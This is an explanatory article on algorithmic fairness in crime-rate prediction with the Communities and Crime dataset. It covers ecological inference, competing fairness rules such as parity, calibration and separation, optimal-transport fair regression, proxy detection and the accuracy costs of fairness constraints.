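Suppose two invented towns each have 10,000 people. One is 10 per cent black and has 30 violent crimes a year, and the other is 40 per cent black and has 90. Across many such pairs, crime would rise steeply with the black share. Yet black and white residents of the same town might be involved in violence at identical rates, with more crime in the second town because it is poorer. Or the rates might differ greatly by race within each town, in either direction. The data would be the same in every case. Statisticians call reasoning from group totals to individuals ecological inference, and it does not work without further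 information or strong assumptions. The correlation of 0.63 between black share and violent crime across communities therefore supports no conclusion about how likely a black or white person is to commit or suffer a violent crime.

Fairness results have the same limit. Suppose a researcher adjusts a model so that its average prediction is the same for both halves of the dataset. More than 80 per cent of the people in a typical community in the "black" half are not black, and they get the same prediction as their black neighbours. A black resident of a town that is 2 per cent black belongs to the other half. Black and white Americans could therefore still live, on average, in places with quite different predictions.

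Differences in population make this worse, because the standard calculations weight every community equally. New York has 6 per cent of the residents in the unnormalised file but is only one of its 2,215 rows. In a hypothetical group of ten communities, one is a city of a million people where the model predicts 180 crimes per 100,000 too many, and the other nine are towns of 10,000 where it predicts 20 per 100,000 too few. The average error is zero, so a fairness check based on averages would find no problem, even though 92 per cent of the group's residents live in the city with the inflated prediction.

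Treating communities as the unit can be reasonable for staffing decisions, because the number of officers in a town affects all its residents, though not equally. Researchers can then ask whether towns with many black residents get worse predictions than other towns with the same recorded crime. Weighting each community by its population, or by its number of black residents, would better reflect how many people are affected. It would also let a few big cities dominate the result, so a careful study would report the result with and without weighting.

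### What the dataset surveys recommend

The two large surveys of fairness datasets offer limited help with group definitions. Le Quy and colleagues conclude that the crime datasets contain historical racial bias and have so many columns that researchers need to select attributes carefully, which is sound advice about a model's inputs. Following earlier papers, they also dropped every column with missing values. However, they repeat the 0.06 cut-off without converting it into a share of residents. Fabris and colleagues list eleven kinds of fairness task for which researchers have used the data, from regression to clustering and privacy, and link to both versions of the file.

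The link to the unnormalised file is probably the most useful thing in either survey for grouping communities by racial composition. With the original percentages, a researcher can set a cut-off at 50 per cent and know that it means half the residents. If the paper then states the cut-off and the number of communities on each side, readers can catch a mistake like the one behind the 219. Repeating the analysis at a second cut-off would show whether the result depends on the choice of cut-off.

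Agarwal and colleagues advise researchers to look for problems in the data when making a model fairer greatly reduces its accuracy. Those problems may call for collecting more data, or they may not call for a technical fix. They found a substantial loss of accuracy on Communities and Crime and suggested using it as a starting point for examining data quality in the two racial groups. To do that, researchers need to know which towns are in each group.

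## What it means for a crime prediction to be fair

After researchers sort communities into groups, a model can treat the groups unequally in several ways. It may predict more crime on average for one group, make larger errors in one group, or give different predictions to two towns that recorded the same amount of crime. Researchers have written a formal rule against each of these, but no model can satisfy all the rules at once on data like Communities and Crime.

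### Five rules

In the formulas below, Y is a community's recorded violent crime rate, f(X) is the rate a model predicts from the other columns, and A is the community's group. P is a probability and E is an average. Two invented towns show how the rules differ. Alder is in the group with more black residents, and Birch is in the other group.

Under statistical parity, which many papers call demographic parity, predictions have the same distribution in every group:

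P(f(X) ≤ t | A = a) = P(f(X) ≤ t), for every rate t and every group a

If Alder's prediction is higher than 90 per cent of those in its group, and Birch's is higher than 90 per cent of those in its own, the two towns must have the same predicted rate, however much crime each recorded. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, whatever cut-off a government picks, acting on the communities above it will then mean acting on the same share of each group. They connect the rule with the "four-fifths" guideline in US employment law, under which an employer's selection rate for any racial group should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate.

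Mean parity applies only to the averages:

E[f(X) | A = a] = E[f(X)], for every group a

If Alder and Birch were the only towns in their groups, their predictions would have to match. In larger groups, the rule doesn't limit how far any two towns' predictions can differ, because a high prediction for Alder can be offset by a low one for another town in its group. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, call this rule the weak form of parity and the full distributional rule the strong form.

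Separation compares only communities with the same recorded crime:

P(f(X) ≤ t | Y = y, A = a) = P(f(X) ≤ t | Y = y), for every t, y and a

If Alder and Birch both recorded 400 violent crimes per 100,000 people, they should be equally likely to get a prediction above 600.

Calibration starts from the prediction instead:

E[Y | f(X) = v, A = a] = v, for every prediction v and every group a

If the model predicts a rate of 600 for both Alder and Birch, the recorded rate should average 600 among towns like Alder and also among towns like Birch. A related rule, sufficiency, requires recorded rates at a given prediction to have the same distribution in each group, but does not require their average to equal the prediction.

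Bounded group loss limits the size of the errors in each group:

E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ, for every group a

Here ℓ measures the error, for example as the square of Y − f(X), and ζ is a limit the researcher chooses. With squared error and a limit of 40,000, predictions for towns like Alder and for towns like Birch could each typically be off by about 200 crimes per 100,000. The limit applies to each group of towns separately, without comparing their predictions.

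### Why a number is harder than a yes or no

A researcher can check most fairness rules for yes-or-no predictions by counting. To test separation, the researcher takes all the communities that were high-crime and compares the share in each group that the model labelled correctly. With a numerical target, there may be only one community that recorded exactly 374.2 crimes per 100,000, so there are no distributions of predictions to compare between groups. Calibration has the same problem, because a model may never make the same prediction twice. Statistical parity doesn't condition on a crime rate, but it must hold at infinitely many values of the threshold t.

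One solution, used by Agarwal and colleagues, is to round predictions to a grid of thresholds. This replaces a single numerical problem with many yes-or-no questions about whether the prediction is at least as high as each threshold. They prove that this changes the measured loss by at most the width of a grid step. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that a grid still introduces error and adds a setting to tune. The recorded rates in the normalised file are already rounded to steps of about 24 crimes per 100,000.

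Steinberg and colleagues avoid the grid by training extra classifiers to predict a community's group. To test separation, one classifier uses only the recorded crime rate, and another uses both the recorded and predicted rates. If the second is more accurate, the predicted rate contains information about race that the recorded rate does not, and separation fails. They convert the improvement into a score from 0 (fair) to 1 (as unfair as possible). A low score can mean either a fair model or a poor classifier, and it is hard to tell which.

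Comparing only averages takes less computation than comparing full distributions, but Steinberg and colleagues warn that it can miss harm. If predictions for one group are scattered widely around the right value and those for the other are close to it, the averages agree even though towns in the first group face much larger errors.

### Calibration and parity conflict

When average recorded crime differs between groups, a calibrated model must break mean parity. The proof takes two lines:

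E[f(X) | A = a] = E[ E[Y | f(X), A = a] | A = a ], because calibration makes the inner average equal to f(X)

E[ E[Y | f(X), A = a] | A = a ] = E[Y | A = a], because averaging the averages gives the overall average

The average prediction in each group therefore equals the average recorded rate in that group. If the recorded averages differ between groups, the predicted averages differ too, which violates statistical parity because it requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group.

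Komiyama and Shimao split the data into two halves, which average very roughly 850 and 320 violent crimes per 100,000 people. Any calibrated model has to reproduce this gap of about 530. A model that satisfies mean parity has to predict the same average for both halves, so its average error must differ between them by about 530. It could predict too little crime for the higher-crime half, too much for the lower-crime half, or some of each.

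Better data or a better algorithm would not resolve the conflict, because even a model that predicted every recorded rate exactly would satisfy calibration, separation and bounded group loss but violate both forms of parity.

Calibration and separation are compatible for a perfect model but usually not for a realistic one. Suppose a calibrated model explains 60 per cent of the variation in recorded rates within each half, and that predictions rise in a straight line with recorded rates. Among towns that recorded 400, the average predictions would be:

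850 + 0.6 × (400 − 850) = 580 in the half with more black residents

320 + 0.6 × (400 − 320) = 368 in the other half

This error is hard for the model to avoid. In a group that averages 850, a town that recorded 400 may have had an unusually quiet year, so its expected rate is higher than 400. The gap of 212 shrinks as the model improves and disappears when it is perfect. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) examines a weaker combination, in which scores are calibrated and people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups. Non-trivial scores can meet both conditions whenever some non-trivial calibrated scores give a higher average to people with a positive outcome in one group and others give a higher average to those in the second.

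### What the conflict implies about injustice

The proof shows that higher average predictions for communities with more black residents are not in themselves evidence of a biased model, because predictions that matched the records exactly would show the same gap. But the proof takes the records as given, so it cannot show that they are accurate, that the difference in crime is acceptable, or that police numbers should follow the predictions. If police departments in one group of communities overstated their assaults by a tenth, a calibrated model would reproduce the overstatement and still pass the test.

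Calibration is also easy to satisfy. A model that predicts 850 for every town in one half and 320 for every town in the other is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish between towns in the same half. According to *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a review of fairness definitions, ordinary models are often calibrated by default if their inputs contain enough information to predict the protected attribute. Models trained on Communities and Crime are likely to be calibrated for this reason, since the inputs include racial composition itself.

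A calibrated score can even hide discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes how someone could pool low-risk and high-risk people and give them all the group's average score. Suppose three towns have expected rates of 200, 400 and 600, and a government sends extra officers to any town with a prediction above 500. An official who wanted to deny officers to the third town could replace all three predictions with 400. The new predictions are still calibrated, but the third town no longer qualifies. The 2019 review likens this kind of manipulation to redlining, the historical practice of judging credit risk by neighbourhood, and notes that nobody can detect it from the scores and outcomes alone, so an auditor would also need to see the inputs.

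### The most accurate prediction under statistical parity

Many predictors satisfy statistical parity, including one that predicts the same crime rate for every town. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) identifies which of these predictors has the lowest squared error. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) independently reaches the same result.

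The derivation starts from the best unconstrained prediction, f\*(x, s), which is the expected recorded rate for a community in group s with inputs x. For any other predictor g, the squared error splits into two parts:

E(Y − g)² = E(Y − f\*)² + E(f\* − g)²

The first part does not depend on g, so the task is to find the g closest to f\* that satisfies parity. Parity means that every group receives the same set of predicted values. We still have to choose those values and decide which town gets each one.

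Towns should keep their order within each group because this makes the total squared change in predictions smaller. Suppose two towns in the same group have original predictions of 200 and 400 and are to receive the values 350 and 600. Giving the lower value to the town with the lower prediction produces squared changes of 22,500 and 40,000, a total of 62,500. The reverse assignment produces 160,000 and 2,500, a total of 162,500. The same holds for any two towns in a group, so towns at the same rank in their respective groups end up with the same prediction.

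To find the value at each rank, let Q₁ and Q₂ be the original predictions at that rank in two groups, and p₁ and p₂ the shares of communities in each group. The best common value q minimises

p₁(q − Q₁)² + p₂(q − Q₂)²

and setting the derivative to zero gives q = p₁Q₁ + p₂Q₂, the weighted average. For any number of groups, the full formula is

g\*(x, s) = Σᵣ pᵣ Qᵣ(Fₛ(f\*(x, s)))

Fₛ gives the town's rank within its own group, Qᵣ gives the prediction at that rank in group r, and the sum averages these predictions over the groups. The underlying mathematics is optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another while moving its values as little as possible.

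In an example with twelve towns, nine are in the first group, with three towns each predicted at 200, 400 and 600. The other three are in the second group, with predictions of 800, 1,200 and 1,600. The group weights are therefore 0.75 and 0.25, and the middle value becomes 0.75 × 400 + 0.25 × 1,200 = 600.

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, original | 200 | 400 | 600 | 400 |
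| Second group, original | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Both groups under statistical parity | 350 | 600 | 850 | 600 |
| First group under mean parity | 400 | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| Second group under mean parity | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |

Le Gouic and colleagues prove that the added squared error equals the average squared distance between the original and the adjusted predictions. Here it is 125,000, the same as if every prediction had moved by about 354 crimes per 100,000 people. Predictions for the smaller group change the most, falling by 450 to 750, while those for the larger group rise by 150 to 250.

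Mean parity adds almost as much to the squared error. The smallest possible increase is 120,000, which comes from adding 200 to every prediction in the first group and subtracting 600 from every prediction in the second. Tierny and colleagues split the disparity in a linear model into a gap between group averages and a gap between group spreads. The same split works for these numbers, with the averages accounting for 120,000 and the spreads for the other 5,000. The gap in spreads still matters if a government sends officers to every town with a prediction above 900, because under mean parity the only such town is in the second group.

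The method ranks each community within its group, so its predictions require data on which group a community belongs to. The cut-off between groups therefore matters a great deal. If researchers split the communities at a population about 3 per cent black, the method ranks two nearly identical towns on either side of the line against different sets of towns. In the example, it raises the prediction for a town in the first group from 600 to 850 and lowers the prediction for a town in the second group from 800 to 350.

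The adjustment uses no crime records, only the model's predictions for a sample of communities in each group. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, for any model, the largest remaining gap between two groups' distributions is on average at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the number of communities in the smaller sample. The largest possible gap is 1. With 970 communities the limit is 0.19, and with 219 it is 0.40. These are worst cases, but a dataset of this size can guarantee little for a small group.

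Which predictions are "most accurate" also depends on the measure of error. Feng and colleagues extend the theory to other measures, including absolute error, which gives less weight to extreme values. If the twelve towns' recorded rates exactly matched the original predictions, minimising absolute error would give both groups predictions of 200, 400 and 600. Only the smaller group's predictions would change.

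### Partial parity

A researcher can also accept some disparity in return for accuracy. For squared error, the best compromise lies on a straight line between the original prediction and the fully adjusted one. Tierny and colleagues give the formula

√ε × f\* + (1 − √ε) × g\*

where ε is the fraction of the original disparity that remains. Setting ε to 0.25 moves each prediction halfway, so the twelve towns get 275, 500 and 725 in the first group and 575, 900 and 1,225 in the second. This removes three-quarters of the disparity, measured in squared distance, and adds only a quarter of the error that full parity would add. Plotting the lowest error at each value of ε gives the accuracy–fairness frontier, and its shape means that the first steps towards parity are the cheapest.

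*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, a newer proposal from April 2026, requires equal distributions only above a threshold α, with the same share of each group above it. The reason is that many decisions affect only the top of a ranking, as when a hospital monitors its highest-risk patients or a city gives subsidised housing to the applicants at the top of its list. The part of each group placed below the threshold keeps its own predictions, except that any value above α is lowered to α. For the part placed above it, the groups share the weighted averages.

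With a threshold of 800 and one-third of each group above it, the first group would get 200, 400 and 850, and the second 800, 800 and 850. The added squared error falls from 125,000 to about 76,000. This method might suit a grant programme that pays for officers in the highest-ranked towns. However, a town with an expected rate of 600 now ranks above one with an expected rate of 1,200, which would be hard to justify if the grant is meant to follow need. According to the paper's impact statement, a poorly chosen threshold may cause unintended allocations or hide deeper inequities. The method is also less useful if every town's staffing varies with its prediction, because there is then no natural threshold.

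### Counterfactual fairness

One can test fairness by asking whether a prediction would have been the same if the group had been different, rather than by comparing groups as they are. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, May 2026) illustrates this with students. Each student has an underlying ability that does not depend on gender, while coursework reflects both ability and gender. To test a prediction, one works out the student's ability, switches the gender, draws new coursework typical of students with that ability and gender, and predicts again. The distribution of predictions should not change.

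They prove that this is equivalent to statistical parity among people with the same V:

P(f(X) ≤ t | V = v, A = a) = P(f(X) ≤ t | V = v), for every t, v and a

The most accurate predictor applies the same method of ranks and weighted averages separately at each level of V, which can give very different results from ordinary parity. In the paper's simulated data, people with high V have high feature values in one group and low ones in the other. Matching people by overall rank therefore pairs those with the highest V in one group with those with the lowest V in the other.

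For crime prediction, V would have to be something like the level of danger a town would face regardless of its racial makeup. No column in the dataset records this, and it is unclear what it would mean to change a town's racial makeup without changing the rest of its history. The theory also assumes that V has the same distribution in every group. If so, equal predictions at each level of V add up to equal predictions overall, so a counterfactually fair model also satisfies statistical parity and conflicts with calibration in the same way that statistical parity does.

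Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias may persist if V is still entangled with the protected attribute or if researchers estimate V badly. Their method also needs a lot of data. Their proven upper limit on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving that limit takes about eight times as many communities.

### Which rule suits a crime rate

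The argument for parity depends on distrusting the recorded gap between groups. Chzhen and colleagues illustrate their method with salaries, where current pay may reflect discrimination against a minority. Their predictor gives the same salary to two candidates who rank equally within their own groups. This keeps the order within each group and removes the whole difference between groups. The same approach would make sense for crime if the records ranked towns correctly within each group but biased recording caused the gap between groups.

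Recording bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap in recorded violent crime between the two halves of this dataset. If both halves had the same true rate, police in the half with more black residents would have to record about 2.7 times as large a share of violence as police in the other half. The national survey implies a reporting difference of only about 14 per cent, so the classification of assaults would have to differ enormously between the groups to explain the rest.

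Another argument for parity is that the gap is real but results from past injustice, such as segregation, and that governments should not build on it. Crime data cannot settle that moral question, but changing the prediction is a strange remedy. In the example, the town with an expected rate of 1,600 receives a prediction of 850, but its residents still live with the higher rate. Whether the lower prediction helps or harms them depends on whether more police would be a burden or a benefit. A government could instead keep the prediction accurate and use it to address the injustice, for instance by spending on services other than police.

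If the prediction is meant to track need, fairness rules based on errors fit better. Under calibration, towns with a predicted rate of 600 have an average actual rate of 600 in either group, so a planner can read the prediction the same way for both. Separation reflects the intuition that towns with equal crime deserve equal treatment, but a single year's count is a noisy measure of need. To satisfy separation, a model may have to ignore information that would improve its forecast for the following year. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere also satisfies separation, so knowing that a model satisfies it is of little use unless researchers also report accuracy.

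Bounded group loss is useful for detecting when a group is neglected. If no model can get the error for one group below the limit, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that researchers need more data or more informative inputs for that group. Unlike a rule that requires equal errors, bounded group loss gives no reason to make predictions worse for one group to match another. But squared error treats a prediction that is 200 too high the same as one that is 200 too low, although the two could have opposite effects on police numbers. Crime rates also tend to vary more within groups that have more crime, which makes a common limit harder to meet for those groups. Agarwal and colleagues allow a different limit for each group, though someone then has to justify the difference.

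All three error-based rules treat recorded crime as the truth, so they are only as reliable as the records. Records of serious violence are probably accurate enough that a planner would learn more from calibration within each group, reported with the size and direction of the errors, than from parity. The case for parity is stronger for drug offences, because the recorded count depends heavily on where officers look, but Communities and Crime has no column for drug offences.

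## What ordinary models learn from the data

Ordinary training puts no limit on how predictions vary with race. What a model learns depends on which columns go with violent crime and how closely those columns go with one another. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the correlation of every column in the unnormalised file with the violent crime rate:

| Column | Correlation with violent crime rate |
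|---|---|
| Children born to parents who never married | 0.74 |
| Children who live with two parents | −0.73 |
| White residents | −0.68 |
| Black residents | 0.63 |
| Households on public assistance | 0.56 |
| Households with investment or rental income | −0.56 |
| Divorced residents | 0.54 |
| Residents in poverty | 0.51 |
| Vacant homes that are boarded up | 0.48 |
| Median household income | −0.40 |
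| Hispanic residents | 0.25 |
| Police officers per 100,000 residents | 0.07 |

(All rows except the income and police rows are percentages.)

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight line accounts for. The percentage of children born to never-married parents therefore accounts for 54 per cent of the variation in violent crime on its own, and poverty for 26 per cent. Adding more columns improves the fit only modestly. *Use of High Dimensional Modeling for automatic variables selection* (2021) searched about 100 columns of the normalised file for the best linear model and chose 23 inputs, which together account for about 67 per cent.

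The 0.07 figure for police officers is not evidence that police have no effect on crime. If violent cities hire more officers and those officers reduce crime, the two effects could cancel out. The figure also covers only the 343 communities with police data, and a few of these have extreme staffing levels, up to 3,437 officers per 100,000 residents compared with a median of 196.

Some columns that do not describe residents also carry information about race. The black share of the police force has a correlation of 0.51 with violent crime, as high as that of poverty, probably because the racial makeup of a police force partly reflects that of its city.

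### A model without the race columns

In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) simulated a naive attempt at predictive policing. They took the 122 inputs of the normalised file, removed those that directly measure race or have missing data, and trained a linear model on the remaining 90. (Dropping 22 police columns, four population shares and six incomes by race would leave 90.) Their protected attribute was the percentage of black residents minus the percentage of white residents, so they needed no cut-off between groups.

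The squared correlation with this racial gap was 0.48 for recorded violent crime and 0.65 for the model's predictions. The predictions followed race more closely than recorded crime did, although the model had no race column.

To find out how, Yeom and colleagues looked for proxies inside the model. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

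They define a component as any part of this sum, including fractions of individual terms:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

A component is a proxy for the protected attribute Z if it scores above a chosen threshold on both of these measures:

association = Cov(P, Z)² ÷ (Var(P) × Var(Z))

influence = Var(P) ÷ Var(Ŷ)

Association is the squared correlation with race. Influence measures how much the component varies across communities relative to the full prediction. Both are necessary, because a column with a large weight is not a proxy if it is unrelated to race, and even one that matches race perfectly does no harm if its weight is close to zero. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting the threshold for either measure much above 0.05.

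A model has infinitely many components, so a computer searches for the values of α that give the greatest influence while keeping association above a set minimum. The exact version of this problem can be hard to solve. An approximate version runs in under a second and never misses a proxy, but it can report one where none exists.

In the crime model, the search found a component that sums 58 of the 90 inputs and has an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. This sum had a correlation of 0.92 with the racial gap and varied about a third as much as the predictions did. No single input had an association above 0.73. Combining inputs can produce a stronger proxy because each input also varies for reasons unrelated to race, such as local rents or the age of the housing, and these variations partly cancel in a sum.

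### Why deleting race or excusing one input fails

When a developer deletes the race columns, the model puts more weight on other columns that carry much of the same information. This is a familiar result in criminal justice. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) left race out of models that predict reoffending. Adding race back did not substantially improve accuracy, and the other inputs could predict a person's race fairly well, though far from perfectly.

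*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* used a more thorough deletion, removing the race, age and immigration columns, the incomes by race, the language columns and most of the police data. Neural networks trained on the remaining 72 inputs still produced average predictions that varied with a community's demographic profile, and reducing this variation made the predictions less accurate.

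Deleting race also makes a disparity harder to correct. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* shows that guessing each community's group from its other columns, then adjusting the predictions as if the guess were right, generally fails to achieve parity. The most accurate fair model without race as an input must use the probability that a community belongs to each group, so it still uses race implicitly.

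Another response is to accept a proxy if there is a good reason to use the input behind it. US law can permit a practice that disadvantages one group if the practice is sufficiently justified. Yeom and colleagues allow for such justifications in their test by letting the user exempt one input. They excuse a proxy if it stops being one when that input is removed, provided it isn't much more closely associated with race than the exempt input.

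Yeom and colleagues looked for proxies for race in Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. They did not have the city's model, so they trained a linear one to imitate its scores for 290,085 people. Its proxies for race were weak even before they exempted gang membership, and afterward every remaining proxy had an association with race below 0.033.

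In the crime model, exempting any one input made almost no difference, because others could take its place. If a user exempts the share of children living with two parents, for example, the model can still use the share of families headed by two parents. The result differs from Chicago's partly because the Chicago model has eight inputs about individuals, while the crime model has 90 averages for whole towns, many of which measure nearly the same thing.

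Overlapping inputs also complicate the measure of influence. Yeom and colleagues found one proxy with an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning its variance was 14.5 times that of the model's predictions. This can happen because large terms can cancel. Suppose two nearly identical inputs have weights of 10 and −9. The first term alone has about 100 times the variance of the sum, yet together the two act like a single input with a weight of 1. A very high influence can therefore reflect overlapping columns rather than a large effect on any town's prediction. The 58-input proxy is better evidence that the model relies on racial information, though other terms could partly offset it too.

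### Why predictions can follow race more closely than crime does

Yeom and colleagues describe the rise from 0.48 to 0.65 as the model amplifying bias, but the model probably does not exaggerate the difference in crime between black and white communities.

Consider four invented towns. Two are mostly white and recorded 200 and 600 violent crimes per 100,000 people. Two are mostly black and recorded 600 and 1,000. If the inputs distinguish the pairs but not the towns within each pair, the most accurate model predicts the average for each pair:

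| | Recorded rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly white town 1 | 200 | 400 |
| Mostly white town 2 | 600 | 400 |
| Mostly black town 1 | 600 | 800 |
| Mostly black town 2 | 1,000 | 800 |

The average gap between the pairs is 400 in both columns, so the model has not exaggerated it. But the squared correlation with race rises from 0.5 to 1, because the differences within each pair have disappeared. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. When a least-squares model preserves the whole racial gap, the effect follows a simple rule:

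association of predictions = association of recorded crime ÷ share of variation explained

In the example, this is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. If the model in Yeom and colleagues' experiment explained 67 per cent of the variation, as the 23-input model did, predictions that preserved the whole gap would have had an association of 0.48 ÷ 0.67 = 0.72. The actual association was 0.65, so the predictions would have understated the racial gap by about 5 per cent. They would have exaggerated it only if the model explained more than 74 per cent of the variation, which is unlikely for a linear model on this dataset.

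The same assumption gives an estimate of what the model kept and what it lost:

| Share of all variation in recorded crime | In the records | In the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the racial gap | 48% | 44% |
| Not linked to the racial gap | 52% | 23% |
| Total | 100% | 67% |

The model reproduced about nine-tenths of the variation in crime rates that is associated with race, but less than half of the remaining variation. Some of what it missed is chance, such as an unusually violent year in a small town, which a good forecast should leave out. Some is probably lasting differences between towns that the census does not measure. For a government that sets police numbers, missing those differences matters more than the average gap, because the model predicts too much crime for a peaceful town with many black residents and too little for a violent town with few.

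### Towns with the same recorded crime

The four towns also show how a model can violate separation, which compares predictions for towns with equal recorded crime. Two of them have a recorded rate of 600, but the model predicts 400 for the mostly white one and 800 for the mostly black one.

Steinberg and colleagues tested for this pattern in the real data using a linear model and groups that they describe as majority black or not, although their cut-off may have been lower. Their separation score measures how much better classifiers can guess a community's group when they use the model's prediction s as well as the recorded crime rate y:

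Σ log [ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, sᵢ) ÷ ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)] ÷ Σ −log ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)

where aᵢ is the community's actual group and ρ is the probability that a classifier gives it. Suppose the recorded rate alone gives a majority-black town a 20 per cent probability of being majority black, and adding the prediction raises this to 50 per cent. If every town were like this one, the score would be log(0.5 ÷ 0.2) ÷ −log(0.2) ≈ 0.57. If the prediction added nothing, the score would be 0.

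They also use a ratio, which compares how likely a given prediction is in each group among communities with the same recorded rate. A ratio of 1 is fair. Tests on simulated data give a sense of the two scales:

| Simulated predictions | Separation score | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.006 | 1.02 |
| Different spread in each group | 0.32 | 1.73 |
| Different average in each group | 0.89 | 9.71 |

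(The slightly negative score is an artefact of the estimation.)

Steinberg and colleagues present their scores for Communities and Crime as graphs rather than exact values. When training put little or no weight on fairness, the model predicted more violence for the black group than for other communities with the same recorded crime rate.

The same model came close to satisfying sufficiency, the rule related to calibration. In *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020) again found that ordinary linear models satisfied it, this time calculating every score on communities left out of training. Imperfect models usually show this pattern when average crime rates differ between groups, so it is not evidence of an avoidable mistake. It still affects towns whose crime rates are low for their group.

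Because the scores depend on how researchers divide the communities, a test that doesn't use groups would be more informative. *FairReweighing* extends the separation score to continuous attributes, so a researcher could apply the extended score directly to the percentage of black residents.

### Limits of these experiments

None of these results show that race or family structure causes crime. The weights in the 23-input model are not causal effects. Poverty has a positive correlation with violent crime, but its weight is −0.124. If that weight were causal, making residents poorer would reduce violence. Median rent has a weight of 0.285 and lower-quartile rent a weight of −0.251, although both have similar negative correlations with crime. A weight describes how crime differs between towns that match on the other 22 inputs, and those towns may differ in many ways that the data do not record.

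The black share of the population keeps a positive weight of 0.196 in the same model. This could reflect segregation, concentrated disadvantage, differences in how police record assaults, or anything else correlated with race that the other columns don't capture. In *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling* (2018), Aliverti, Lum and colleagues raise a similar problem with re-arrest data, where it is hard to separate differences in enforcement from differences in criminal activity. The problem is probably smaller for serious violence.

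The experiments are also poor evidence about deployed systems, because the data are old and contain no crime figures from before 1995. A police department would know how much violence a town had last year and the year before, and those figures would capture many of the local differences that the census misses. A model given them might rely much less on family structure, housing and other proxies for race, although it would also reproduce any lasting errors in how the police record crime.

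## What happens when models are made to satisfy a fairness rule

Models trained in the ordinary way on Communities and Crime reproduce most of the racial gap in recorded crime, and deleting the race columns does not remove the gap. Since 2013 researchers have therefore changed the training by altering the inputs, penalising disparity or limiting it. They then report how much the disparity fell and how much the prediction error rose. Most researchers use the normalised file, where 0.1 on the crime scale is about 243 violent crimes per 100,000 people.

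### Equalising the averages

The 2013 study that brought the dataset into fairness research fitted linear models that minimise squared error under a constraint. One constraint requires the average prediction to be the same in both groups. Another requires the average residual, the difference between the recorded and predicted rates, to be the same in both groups. Under the second constraint, a model can predict more crime for one group, but it cannot, on average, overestimate crime more in one group than in the other. This constraint is much weaker, since an ordinary linear model with a column for the group already meets it on the training data.

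The study also let users name "explanatory" attributes that they regard as legitimate reasons for part of the gap. The method uses these attributes to estimate how likely each community is to belong to each group. It then compares communities with similar likelihoods to separate the part of the gap that the attributes account for from the rest.

Komiyama and Shimao left the training alone and changed the inputs. They first predict every input column from the protected attribute, then keep only what is left over:

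U = X − S(SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀX

Here X holds the inputs, S the protected attribute and U the new inputs for an ordinary linear model. With two groups, this measures each town against the average of its own group. Suppose unemployment averages 8 per cent in one group and 5 per cent in the other. A town with 9 per cent in the first group and a town with 6 per cent in the second both enter the model as one point above their group's average. Komiyama and Shimao also equalised the spread of each column across the groups, because the spreads differ too. Unemployment rates, for example, vary little in the half of the dataset with fewer black residents and widely in the other half.

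They compared their method with ordinary least squares and with the figures from the 2013 study. To calculate the scores, they split the data into ten parts, predicted each part with a model trained on the other nine, and averaged the results.

| Method | Gap in average prediction | Chance that a town from the half with more black residents gets the higher prediction | Typical error (root mean squared) |
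|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Two-stage method | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Two-stage method, two inputs excused | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 2013 study, equal averages | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2013 study, explanatory attributes excused | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

(The third column compares one random town from each half, so 0.5 means that the prediction gives no clue to the group.)

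The ordinary model's gap of 0.22 equals the gap in the records. The two-stage method removes about nine-tenths of it but raises the typical error substantially, from about 340 to 440 crimes per 100,000. Recorded rates in the file have a standard deviation of 0.23, so predicting the overall average for every town would give a typical error of 0.23. Compared with that baseline, the ordinary model explains about 63 per cent of the variation in recorded crime, the two-stage model 39 per cent and the strict 2013 model 24 per cent.

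The two excused inputs were the percentage of women who are divorced and the percentage of residents who immigrated in the last three years. Leaving them unadjusted restored half of the original gap and most of the lost accuracy. The algorithm cannot settle whether a town's divorce rate is a legitimate reason to predict more violence there, which is a moral and practical question. But the answer affects the result more than the choice between the two-stage method and the strict 2013 method does.

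The two-stage method also works on a continuous attribute. When Komiyama and Shimao protected median income instead of race, the absolute correlation between income and the predictions fell from 0.50 to 0.04, and the typical error rose from 0.14 to 0.17.

### The least that equal averages can cost

A short calculation shows how much of this loss any method would have to accept. Take a model that is right on average in both groups, and suppose we want to shrink the gap between the groups' average predictions by δ. If a share p of communities is in the higher-crime group, the cheapest way is to lower every prediction there by (1 − p)δ and raise every prediction in the other group by pδ. The average squared error then rises by

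p(1 − p)²δ² + (1 − p)p²δ² = p(1 − p)δ²

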